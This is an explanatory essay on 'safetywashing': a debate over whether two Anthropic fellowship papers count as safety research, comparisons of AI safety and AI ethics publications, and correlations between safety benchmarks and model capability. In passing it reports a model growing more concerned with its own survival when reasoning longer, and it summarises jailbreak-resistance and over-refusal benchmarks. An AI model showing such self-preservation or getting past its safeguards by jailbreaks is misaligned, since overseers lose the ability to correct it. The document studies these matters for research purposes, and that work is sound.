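Joseph asked whether this was a central example of safetywashing, meaning branding capabilities research as safety research, and later added that the researchers probably hadn't done it intentionally. Someone replied that Joseph simply disagreed with the researchers. Joseph then suggested the term "accidental safetywashing".

A defender of the programme objected that if safetywashing is like greenwashing, it requires intent, so accidental safetywashing makes as little sense as accidental first-degree murder. The defender considered the programme innocent because most of its research was aimed at safety and its mentors cared about the subject. The defender also considered it innocent under the 2024 definition, because the dual-use elicitation paper had safety applications and openly advertised its value for capabilities. The paper's abstract does advertise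 that value, but the point is less convincing as a defence of the programme, since readers who heard of the paper through a safety fellowship had already seen it described differently.

A commenter who knew several of the authors asked why Joseph didn't just call the papers bad safety research. The commenter was confident that the authors sincerely cared about safety, guessed that both papers were good for safety on balance, and saw "safetywashing" as closer to a personal attack.

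Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had not looked into the two papers and made no claim about their authors, but objected to treating the suspicion as a personal attack that needs unusually strong evidence. Habryka argued that billions of dollars depend on building more capable AI, and that anyone would be suspicious of researchers who worked on "cigarette safety" at a big tobacco company.

The authors' acquaintance thought the comparison failed because tobacco scientists hadn't usually spent years in a community worried about cigarettes before joining the company. Anthropic's supervisors, and many of their colleagues, had come from a community worried about AI. If the supervisors were deliberately passing off capabilities work as safety work, some true believers would probably have resigned and said so. A simpler explanation was that the supervisors were wrong, perhaps because of distorted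 information or an insular environment.

Habryka replied that most fellows hadn't spent many years in the safety community, though the acquaintance had been talking about the supervisors. A more general reply was that a good background offers limited protection, since tobacco companies' statisticians had also trained under honest professors. Habryka also knew people who had worked closely with Anthropic and thought they would call its research safetywashing. Habryka said they kept quiet partly because of non-disclosure agreements, but also that Anthropic has said it doesn't plan to enforce them. Habryka recalled that many FTX employees knew of the recklessness there, but few people spoke about it publicly. Neither silence nor reports from unnamed people are therefore strong evidence of whether something is wrong.

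The two turned out to have meant different things by safetywashing. The acquaintance had been denying deliberate deception, which Habryka said nobody had alleged. Habryka meant research that incentives have skewed, so that its mistakes tend to benefit the company, or so that the company's interests explain it better than a neutral concern about risk does. People could do such research while sincerely believing that they were reducing danger.

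Habryka's version is more useful for studying the safety label because outsiders could look for the pattern it describes, whereas intentions are mostly hidden. If incentives skew the research, borderline projects at a company should have commercial value more often than borderline projects elsewhere, and the mistakes in their safety arguments should mostly favour publication. Of the two disputed papers, ICM fits this pattern better. It would save Anthropic money on human labels, so the company's interests could easily explain why somebody thought it was safety research. In the other paper, Anthropic's own models get distracted when they think for longer, and one of them becomes more concerned with its survival. These findings may help Anthropic fix the models, but they aren't an obvious thing for a company to publicize.

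Habryka admitted that such bias is hard to detect in a particular case, because people are good at deceiving themselves. Researchers can still be blamed even if the definition leaves out intent. One commenter argued that those who give a company a fig leaf are responsible for it even if they have convinced themselves that the work is fine. Another thought that accusing people mostly makes them defensive, and that it is better to show them the harm. Whether the elicitation paper is safety research doesn't depend on who is to blame, since sincere researchers can write a capabilities paper.

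### Where the tests disagree

Much of the disagreement came from people using different tests for what counts as safety research, so they could all have been right about the facts and still disagreed about the label. Joseph looked mostly at what the papers contain and what they would probably change, the authors' acquaintance relied heavily on motive, and Thomas considered the effect of the whole programme.

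*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* partly meets the topic test because of its 15 safety tasks, and fully meets it if ordinary unreliability counts as a harm. The project's history suggests a safety motive, which is enough for Harding and Kirk-Giannini. The paper is a borderline case under Riedel and Deibel's rule, since a company that sells reasoning models would want to know when reasoning backfires even if nobody there worried about transformative AI.

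The effect could go either way, because developers who know about a failure can fix it, and the fix may simply make the model better. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) treats inverse scaling in models that process sound as a performance problem to fix. When its researchers rewarded good reasoning, accuracy rose with longer reasoning to a peak of 76.5%. When they also penalized needless reasoning, accuracy reached 77.1% with chains of only about 35 to 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). They may not have needed the fellows' paper, but their work shows that the subject is useful to someone with no interest in safety.

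The tests give more conflicting results for *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Supervising superhuman models is a standard safety topic, though the experiments could have appeared in a paper about cheaper training. If the authors' acquaintance is right that they are sincere, the paper passes the ordinary motive test. It almost certainly fails Riedel and Deibel's test, because any company would like to stop paying for labels. Its effect on capabilities could be measured immediately, but its effect on safety depends on whether the coherent labels are also the ones people would want.

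A later theoretical paper, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), developed the capabilities side by trying to explain how ICM and similar methods improve a model's accuracy without outside supervision. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, so the most coherent set of answers is the one with the shortest description according to the pretrained model. Preferring short descriptions keeps a model from fitting the few known answers too closely and doing badly on everything else. This is general machine-learning theory, and "self-improvement" is more or less what Joseph had worried about. But the theory also covers debate, in which models argue for different answers. Debate is one of the best-known proposals for scalable oversight, so belonging to this family of methods doesn't rule out a use in safety.

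### The follow-up in March 2026

In March 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues from MATS, the Anthropic fellowship and Anthropic published *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a study of how unsupervised elicitation can go wrong. They tested such methods on problems that would probably arise in real use. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, which trains a model on easy labelled examples in the hope that it will apply what it learns to harder ones.

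One problem is that the data may contain something more noticeable than the truth. Canavan and colleagues added irrelevant features such as flattery or unusual punctuation to mathematical solutions, and the most noticeable ones made the methods less accurate. On political statements and online comments, most methods picked up political leaning or toxicity, although the prompt clearly asked for something else.

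The second problem is that dangerous events are rare. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious, and made the training data 50%, 99% or 100% safe. The unsupervised methods did much worse on this task than on mathematics. They did poorly even with balanced data, partly because they responded to features such as length, and they often got worse when the data contained few or no malicious examples.

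The third problem is questions without a factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions. A good method should have given the opinions middling scores, but many methods scored them with at least as much confidence as the mathematics. One method classified every politically liberal answer as correct.

Canavan and colleagues hoped to do better by combining several measurements of what a model represents as true, and by combining unsupervised training with easy labelled examples. Both approaches sometimes helped, but no method was reliably good on all three problems. They also warned that failures might go undetected. A company using such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice would have no correct answers to check against, and might find out that the method didn't work only after a disaster.

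These results support Joseph's technical objection, because one of the methods ended up labelling answers by political slant, which is a coherent way to label them. They also weaken the assumption that this kind of training finds the most natural extension of good behaviour, or at least suggest that what is natural for a model may not be what its developers want. The evidence is indirect, because Canavan and colleagues didn't test ICM or any other method that fine-tunes the model. They used a method that needs less compute and often produces labels of similar accuracy. They also acknowledged that some of their datasets, such as the mixture of mathematics and politics, weren't very realistic.

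The follow-up is safety research by almost any test, but that doesn't settle how to label the earlier paper. Crash-testing a car is safety research, but that doesn't make the car itself safety research. If later use by safety researchers were enough to make a paper safety research, later use by capabilities researchers would have to count too, and *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* would be a reason to label the earlier paper capabilities research. The first large language models would also qualify as safety research, since safety researchers have studied them ever since.

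The follow-up can change the forecast of the earlier paper's effect. In August 2025 a reader had to guess whether anyone would check that coherent labels were safe to rely on. By March 2026 people in the same programme had checked, found serious problems and published their datasets for others to test new methods on. If developers use those datasets before they trust a model to supervise itself, the elicitation paper will have contributed to something useful for safety. If they adopt the cheap labels without the checks, Joseph's description of the paper will look about right.

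## Bias and ethics research outside the label

Joseph complained that two papers didn't deserve their safety label. Critics of the field also complain that a lot of research on harm from AI never gets the label. Most of this research is called AI ethics, which covers discrimination, loss of privacy, unaccountable decisions and other harms that AI systems do to people and groups. One well-known study found that a health-care algorithm already in use referred too few Black patients. Work like this is safety research under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition. It is also hard to accuse of safetywashing, because scores on many bias benchmarks correlate little with general capabilities.

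The exact reverse of godfathering would be to leave a paper out because ethics researchers wrote it. Nobody seems to have tested for this directly either. The closest evidence comes from three large studies that sort papers into the two fields: *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller; *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026); and *Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro.

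| Study | Where the papers came from | What decides the field | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Keywords | 2,874 safety, 2,959 ethics, 609 mixed |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Two ethics conferences since 2018; an earlier safety review, 35 labs and individual researchers | The paper's source | 1,780 safety, 1,775 ethics |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | A language model's judgement of the main focus | 2,182 safety, 4,226 ethics |

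All three studies assume that AI safety and AI ethics are separate fields, but that is a choice. *AI safety* (2020), an earlier count of publications, searched for 11 areas of AI safety, including AI ethics, fairness and privacy. By that rule, all of the ethics papers in the three studies would be safety papers.

### One abstract under different rules

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the language model Llama 3 before and after alignment training. The training reduced biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1% when they asked the model directly whether it agreed with stereotypes, such as a link between "black" and "revolver". They also asked the model to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model would link "black" with the negative words half the time. The original model did so 64.1% of the time, and the aligned one 91.4%.

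Sun and colleagues examined the model's internal activity and found that the aligned version tended to treat "black" and "white" as colours, which they think is why its safeguards didn't activate. When they made a smaller Llama 3 represent the two words as races, the bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The harm they studied, racial stereotyping, is a standard topic in AI ethics, but the cause (alignment training) and the method (mechanistic interpretability) are standard topics in AI safety.

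Roytburg and Miller score a paper by the share of its matched keywords that are on their safety list, so 1 is purely safety, 0 is purely ethics and anything in between is mixed. Going by their published lists, *Aligned but Blind* would score 0.5, because its abstract matches one safety keyword ("guardrails") and one ethics keyword ("bias mitigation"). Rewording the abstract could change this classification even if the experiments stayed the same. The paper would be purely ethics if the abstract said "safety mechanisms", as the introduction does, instead of "safety guardrails", and purely safety if it said "a new way to reduce bias" instead of "a new bias mitigation strategy".

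Some of the keywords are also very general. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so an audit of hiring software that mentions testing matches it. The list also includes "explainability", so a paper on how to explain a refused loan to the applicant may count as safety research. A paper on chatbots that spread falsehoods could match "truthfulness" on the safety list or "misinformation" on the ethics list, depending on which word it uses.

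Roytburg and Miller knew that keywords match many irrelevant papers. In a trial on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the false-positive rate was 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash check every paper that matched a keyword, which cut the set from 11,831 papers to 6,442. Two people reviewed 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. The remaining papers therefore probably belong to one field or the other, but the score used to place them still comes from the keywords.

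The other studies would classify *Aligned but Blind* differently. Silva and Oduro assign social bias in language models to ethics unless a paper studies it mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models, so they would probably call it ethics. But they also assign interpretability to safety if it gives general insight into how models work, so the paper is a borderline case. The wording of the abstract would hardly affect how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify it, because they count everything at the two ethics conferences as ethics and look for safety papers elsewhere.

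### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller used their labels to study a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the data. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. If people chose their co-authors without regard to field, the figure would be about half.

The sorting rule produces part of this result, because two authors with pure but opposite labels can't have written a paper together. An author's label comes from all of that author's papers, so a joint paper affects both authors' labels. If the paper matches an ethics keyword, the safety researcher is no longer purely safety, and if it matches only safety keywords, the ethics researcher is no longer purely ethics.

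The collaborations across the divide must involve people with mixed records, who make up 51% of the network and whom Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned to the side they lean towards. Two people who write all their papers together always get the same label. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% was significantly higher than in networks with randomly shuffled labels. But shuffling breaks the connection between authors' labels and the papers they share, so it can't show how much of the 83.1% comes from the labelling rule.

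Their network of papers is better evidence, because each paper is labelled from its own text. It links any two papers that share an author, and 71.2% of the links are within one field, compared with the roughly half again expected by chance. People seem to stay mostly in one field, though less strictly than the more widely quoted figure suggests.

They also measured how many pairs of researchers are linked by a chain of co-authors. Chains of up to five steps link 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. They take this as a sign that the fields are separated. But such chains link only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be linked to a random safety researcher than to a random ethics researcher. The 16.9% figure is therefore low partly because ethics researchers are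 only loosely connected to each other.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors are on 58.0% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics. However, the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so well-connected people are nearly as important for contact between any two groups in this network. The study also leaves out preprints, which safety researchers rely on heavily, and it can't detect people who read and use each other's work without writing papers together.

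### What the two literatures share

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who also wrote the 2025 review of safety papers, compared what the ethics and safety fields study. They drew up lists of specific risks, 60 from ethics papers and 56 from safety papers, and similar lists of remedies. One of them read the titles and abstracts of all 3,555 papers and gave each paper up to three categories, first from its own field's list and then from both lists together. If an ethics paper fits a category from the safety list, the fields overlap in that category.

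They highlight seven shared risks:

- models that nobody can interpret or explain;
- badly specified requirements;
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others can't reproduce;
- weak governance;
- secrecy about training data;
- data that changes after training;
- malicious use.

Ethics and safety researchers often approach a shared risk differently. When a model's data changes, for example, ethics researchers ask whether it still treats groups fairly, and safety researchers ask whether it still works. Other concerns belong almost entirely to one field, such as people being unable to appeal an automated decision (ethics) or AI systems that improve themselves (safety).

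The comparison depends on how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose their papers. They collected part of the safety set from 35 labs and individual researchers, so some papers were included partly because of who produced them, although each also had to meet their criteria for content. They count a paper as ethics if it appeared at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, or at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Their ethics set therefore includes a 2020 AIES paper about controlling artificial general intelligence, which Silva and Oduro classify as safety. Misplaced papers like this would make the fields look more alike than they are. Nobody independently checked the risk categories.

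Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how much each field discusses the other. They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field and on how far it combines the two fields' ideas. They classed the 95.4% of papers that scored low on both as disengagement. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 combine the fields' ideas without much discussion of the other field, 59 combine ideas and discuss the other field, and 32 discuss the other field mainly to reject its approach. Such rejection is rare, but it is about four times as common in ethics papers (1.48%) as in safety papers (0.34%).

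"Disengagement" is a misleading name for much of this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper on a faster way to detect unusual inputs gets the same low scores if its authors had no reason to mention ethics. Most papers in any field don't discuss most neighbouring fields. Showing that 95.4% is unusually high would require the same figure for two fields that nobody considers divided, such as computer vision and robotics.

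The scores are also somewhat subjective. The researchers' scores for 272 papers agreed only moderately with the model's, at 0.48 and 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

The 59 papers that do both are mostly about values and governance, especially the question of whose values a model should follow. About 31% of them deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None deals with robustness to attack, the subject of 20% of the disengaged papers.

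### The growth of safety research and the harms it mentions

Silva and Oduro found that safety papers overtook ethics papers at the ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of all papers) to 1,282 (6.4%). Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 but stayed between 5% and 7% of the total.

Part of the growth may come from how Silva and Oduro define safety. They count research on attacks as safety if the target is a large language model, but as reliability if it is a narrow image classifier. A team that attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would therefore be counted as moving into safety, even if it used the same methods. But a thirteenfold rise in share is too large to be only an artefact of the definition, and other researchers also date the field's institutional rise to about 2023.

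They then looked in the abstracts for harm to people or social groups and found it in 246 of the 2,182 safety papers (11.3%) and 3,286 of the 4,226 ethics papers (77.8%). Only eight safety papers mention race, six of them only as a dataset attribute, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities.

The definitions account for much of this difference. Silva and Oduro define ethics as research on harms to people and groups, so it is to be expected that most ethics abstracts mention such harms. They also don't count catastrophic risk or "harmful content" alone as harm to people. An abstract about stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent could therefore count as mentioning no harm to people, even though the purpose is to prevent deaths. Papers about racial bias in language models are normally classified as ethics, so few could have appeared under safety.

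Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their rule guarantees part of the result, and they also report measures that depend less on the rule. Across both fields, 254 papers focus on race. Only three of these describe the racial harm in the language of safety, and 55% of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5% of all the papers. Researchers on racial harm therefore seldom use safety language themselves, whatever label others would give them. The study covers only titles and abstracts, and it misses papers that imply a community without naming it, such as those that refer to "dark-skinned patients".

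Silva and Oduro take these results as support for the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he stood for all humanity. They conclude that the difference between a catastrophe and a bias is who is harmed, not how severe the harm is. Their counts fit this explanation but can't establish it, because they measure what researchers write about, not why.

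Safety research is also less focused on catastrophe than people usually assume, judging by these counts. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 papers (1.3%) are about controlling AI systems, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk, and 37% of the safety abstracts describe no harm. A paper on how a toy model represents numbers can get the safety label without naming anyone it might protect, while a paper on a medical algorithm that fails Black patients normally doesn't get it. This difference is hard to justify by how severe the harms are, though interpretability may prevent serious harm later.

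### Institutions or subject matter

Roytburg and Miller think the divide between safety and ethics research is more social and institutional than intellectual, since the fields share many concerns. Researchers in the two fields rarely meet because they have different conferences, university departments and funders.

Separate funding is a plausible explanation for the divide, because a bias researcher may never see a call for proposals from a funder who worries about catastrophe. But a co-author network can't show why the two groups are separate, and none of the three studies traces grants. Separate conferences can't be the whole explanation either, because Silva and Oduro found that 97.1% of safety papers and 65.8% of ethics papers appeared at the same seven general conferences on machine learning and language.

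The other explanation is that the fields study different problems and need different skills. Silva and Oduro recorded the methods and evidence in each paper:

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Inside of the model | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on the model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
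| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Someone who can trace a calculation through a neural network may not know how to interview nurses about a hospital's software, and the reverse is at least as likely. People with such different training would write few papers together even if one foundation funded them all. But training and funding overlap as explanations, because funders influence which problems people work on and which skills they learn.

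One way to test whether a difference in skills separates bias research from safety research would be to compare papers that use the same method to study different harms. *Aligned but Blind*, which studies race, uses much the same tools as research on deception in language models. If interpretability researchers who study race rarely write with or cite those who study deception, a difference in skills can't be the reason. It would then make sense to look at grants, employers and reputation.

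### Joining the fields or keeping them apart

The best argument for joining the fields is that one field's safeguards can cause harm that researchers in the other know how to detect. Silva and Oduro list papers on how toxicity filters and alignment training can harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. A company might add a filter and report a lower rate of toxic answers without noticing that the filter also blocks harmless messages in that dialect. Safety researchers who never measure the effect on different groups would count the filter as a success. Sun and colleagues found a similar problem with alignment training, which made the model look better on direct questions but worse on indirect ones.

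Roytburg and Miller propose benchmarks that test safety and ethics together, for example by requiring a model to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards while treating groups fairly. They also want conference tracks where technical and social scientists must write papers together and a mixed panel reviews them. Each field could also borrow the other's methods. Interpretability could help auditors find out why a system discriminates, and ethics researchers could use their experience of involving the public to help decide which human values a model should learn.

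People in both fields have reasons to be wary of a merger. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument" from ethics, that concern about unlikely future disasters takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Someone who believes this might expect a merged field to make the problem worse, because the side with more money would set the priorities. Safety researchers complain that calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to turn into changes to a model. A joint panel might also reject good work for lacking the other field's methods, such as an interview study with no benchmark or a mathematical paper with no interviews.

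Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour work on shared problems but doubt that the communities and their philosophies should merge. Separate groups can follow independent lines of research that a forced synthesis would dilute. Open conflict can also help, because people who reject a field's assumptions are more likely to notice them. Even ignoring each other can help, by letting researchers get on with technical work and avoid a political argument that could cost them their funding. Silva and Oduro criticise safety research, but they also warn against reading their results as a case for absorbing research on race into safety research on its existing terms.

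These objections are much stronger against a merger than against joint work on particular problems. A specialist in facial recognition and a specialist in AI systems that resist shutdown may have little to gain from sharing a department. Joint work would help with the toxicity filter, because neither its developers nor an outside auditor can judge it properly alone. A funder could require anyone with a grant for such a filter to report how often it wrongly blocks speakers of different dialects, and could pay an ethics researcher to help measure this. They could all do this without first agreeing on whether the measurement counts as safety research.

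## Capabilities correlation as a test of safety benchmarks

People can argue for years about names, motives and kinds of harm without agreeing on what to label as safety research. *Safetywashing* proposes measuring a safety benchmark's capabilities correlation instead, on a scale from −100% to 100%. A high correlation suggests that the benchmark mainly measures capability.

### Calculating the correlation

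The calculation starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. *Safetywashing* uses 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exams) and several tests of common sense and logic. Its researchers filled in one table for 27 base models, which have only learned to continue a text, and another for 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. The procedure for each table is:

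1. Subtract each benchmark's mean from its scores and divide by the standard deviation, so that every column has mean 0 and variance 1. Without this step, benchmarks with widely spread scores would count for more.
2. Find the first principal component. This is the set of weights, one per benchmark and with squares that add up to 1, that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible.
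3. Use the weights to give each model a single capabilities score.
4. Run the same models on a safety benchmark, reversing its scale if necessary so that higher always means safer.
5. Rank the models by capabilities score and by safety score, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

If zᵢⱼ is model i's normalised score on benchmark j, and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight, then

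capabilities score of model i = Σⱼ wⱼ zᵢⱼ

capabilities correlation = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. (This version of Spearman's formula works when no two models tie.)

A capabilities correlation can be calculated by hand for five imaginary models and two capability benchmarks. When there are only two benchmarks and they rise together, their weights are always 1/√2 each. Rank 1 is the lowest.

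| Model | Knowledge test | Mathematics test | Capabilities score | Capability rank | Safety score | Safety rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.80 | 1 | 52 | 1 |
| B | 50 | 25 | −1.10 | 2 | 58 | 2 |
| C | 60 | 45 | 0.20 | 3 | 61 | 3 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 0.50 | 4 | 75 | 5 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 2.20 | 5 | 70 | 4 |

Model D, for example, is 10 points above the mean on the knowledge test, which has a standard deviation of 14.1, so its normalised score there is 0.71. It is exactly average at mathematics, so its capabilities score is 0.71/√2, or 0.50. Only D and E rank differently for safety and capability, each by one place. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9, or 90%. It would still be 90% if D had scored 95 for safety, because the correlation depends only on the order of the scores.

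In this example, the capabilities score accounts for 96% of the variance in the two tests. In the real tables, the figure is 70.8% among chat models and 78.3% among base models, so one number per model captures most of the variation across 12 benchmarks. The chat models' scores run from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

A commenter under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* asked why the analysis used a principal component instead of a plain average of the benchmarks. One of the researchers replied that the principal component gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the models well, but suspected that an average would lead to much the same conclusions.

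*Safetywashing* also reports a compute correlation, which replaces the capabilities score with the amount of computation used to train each model. Where developers hadn't published that amount, the researchers estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens. They had compute figures for 21 of the 26 chat models.

The researchers judge whether a correlation is high by comparing it with the correlations between capability benchmarks, which average 67.5% among chat models, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. They also cite the 81.5% correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to test similar skills. They count anything below 40% as low. A safety benchmark with a correlation of 75% is therefore about as closely tied to general capability as one capability test usually is to another.

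### The results for models of 2024

About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to be highly correlated with capabilities. These are some of the main results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| ETHICS | Recognising what people consider right and wrong | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| ANLI | Logical inference, with questions chosen to fool older models | 81.5% | 74.5% |
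| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% | 64.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% | 80.4% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% | 14.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% | −31.6% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% | 30.8% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-optimised jailbreaks | −28.4% | −61.5% |
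| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% | −79.2% |
| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks that another model wrote | −42.8% | −78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% | −48.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinions back | −66.8% | −65.6% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Lacking knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −81.1% | −90.8% |
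| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% | −88.4% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −92.5% |

(A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to ignore its safeguards.)

The MT-Bench result is the most awkward for alignment researchers, because the benchmark is a standard measure of how well a model satisfies human preferences. A language model grades the answers to 80 multi-part questions, using criteria designed to match what people like. People like intelligent answers, so a more capable model will usually seem better aligned. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for one of two anonymous models' answers, the correlation with capabilities was 62.1%, a little lower than on MT-Bench.

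Among the machine ethics tests, more capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can tell that an act is wrong, but worse on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, which measure what the model does. *Safetywashing* suggests that tests of moral knowledge measure capability and tests of behaviour don't, but warns against relying on this distinction without measuring each test's correlation with capabilities, because plausible distinctions have failed before.

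Robustness is its best example of such a failure. One can argue that robustness concerns rare failures rather than average performance, just as resistance to poison doesn't make a person more intelligent, or that a truly intelligent system wouldn't fall for crude tricks. Both arguments apply about equally well to ANLI and to jailbreaks, but ANLI's correlation with capabilities is above 80%, while the correlations for jailbreaks are negative. Similarly, for image models, accuracy on a collection of naturally confusing photographs had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to tiny, deliberately calculated changes to images had a correlation of −41.8%.

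Making a test adversarial doesn't necessarily make it less correlated with capabilities. AdvGLUE alters questions from GLUE, an ordinary language test, with typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences. Its correlation with capabilities was 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the original questions.

How a benchmark is scored can matter as much as its questions. When the researchers had chat models answer TruthfulQA in their own words, the capabilities correlation for truthfulness alone was 32.8%, since a model can stay truthful by saying "I have no comment". The correlation rose to 72.9% when answers also had to be informative.

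The large negative correlations for WMDP are less surprising, because they nearly follow from its design. WMDP is a knowledge test scored in reverse, and a model that knows more chemistry will usually know more dangerous chemistry. Such a test is still useful for judging methods like unlearning, since a model can't improve its score just by becoming more capable.

*Safetywashing* says that using base models instead of chat models generally makes little difference to the correlations, which is true for the top of the table but not for the bias and jailbreak tests. The correlation for ambiguous BBQ questions changes sign, and the jailbreak correlations are much more strongly negative for base models. This is probably because base models haven't learned to refuse, so those that are better at following a harmful request do so. Training models to refuse changes this relationship, so a benchmark's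 correlation depends on training as well as on the questions.

These models, which included Llama-2, Llama-3 and Falcon, were all openly available and dated from 2024 or earlier. The researchers left closed models out of the main analysis for technical reasons. When they added GPT-4o separately, it was clearly ahead of all the others. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o.

### Tests on newer models

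In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues came closest to repeating the study. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 that ranked models reliably. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured, such as reasoning, bias or privacy, instead of calculating one capabilities score. They then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked models more similarly than benchmarks in different groups did.

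Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own group. This held for 27 models released before October 2024 and for 26 released after it. But when the benchmarks in a group hardly agree, a bias test can show this pattern with only a modest correlation with capability. The result therefore doesn't contradict the low capability correlations for bias in *Safetywashing*.

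BBQ again looks like a test of reasoning. Desai and colleagues averaged accuracy on its ambiguous and disambiguated questions and compared the resulting ranking of models with those from other benchmarks. On average, the correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

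Another of the paper's examples shows how knowledge can make a model look more biased. In DecodingTrust-Fair, a model is given a person's race, gender, age and education and must predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The benchmark penalises the model for giving different groups different answers. A model that knows more about actual inequality may be more likely to use that knowledge in its predictions and get a worse score.

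Refusal is the clearest exception. Some benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test for over-refusal, or turning down harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other. The over-refusal test OR-Bench was much closer to other over-refusal tests than to tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found the same trade-off in a larger set of models. They tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and looked for a small number of underlying traits that could explain the scores. One trait explained only 47% of the variance between models, while three explained 77%. The three were how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests that are harmful only in context. Truthfulness and strictness were almost uncorrelated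 (0.01). The study didn't measure general capability, but if all eight benchmarks mainly measured it, a single trait should have explained much more of the variance.

For benchmarks of agents (models that use tools and act over many steps), the correlation with capabilities depends on the metric. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on R-Judge, in which a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated with MMLU at 0.71, but the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe correlated at only 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, so a capabilities correlation from a handful of models may mean very little.

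Researchers have also begun to use the correlations to choose their tests. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the data and code from *Safetywashing* to evaluate models on nine benchmarks of ethics, jailbreaks, bias and calibration that it calls "safetywashing-proof". That name is too strong because, as *Safetywashing* acknowledges, a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, and the correlations could change with newer models.

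### The calibration example

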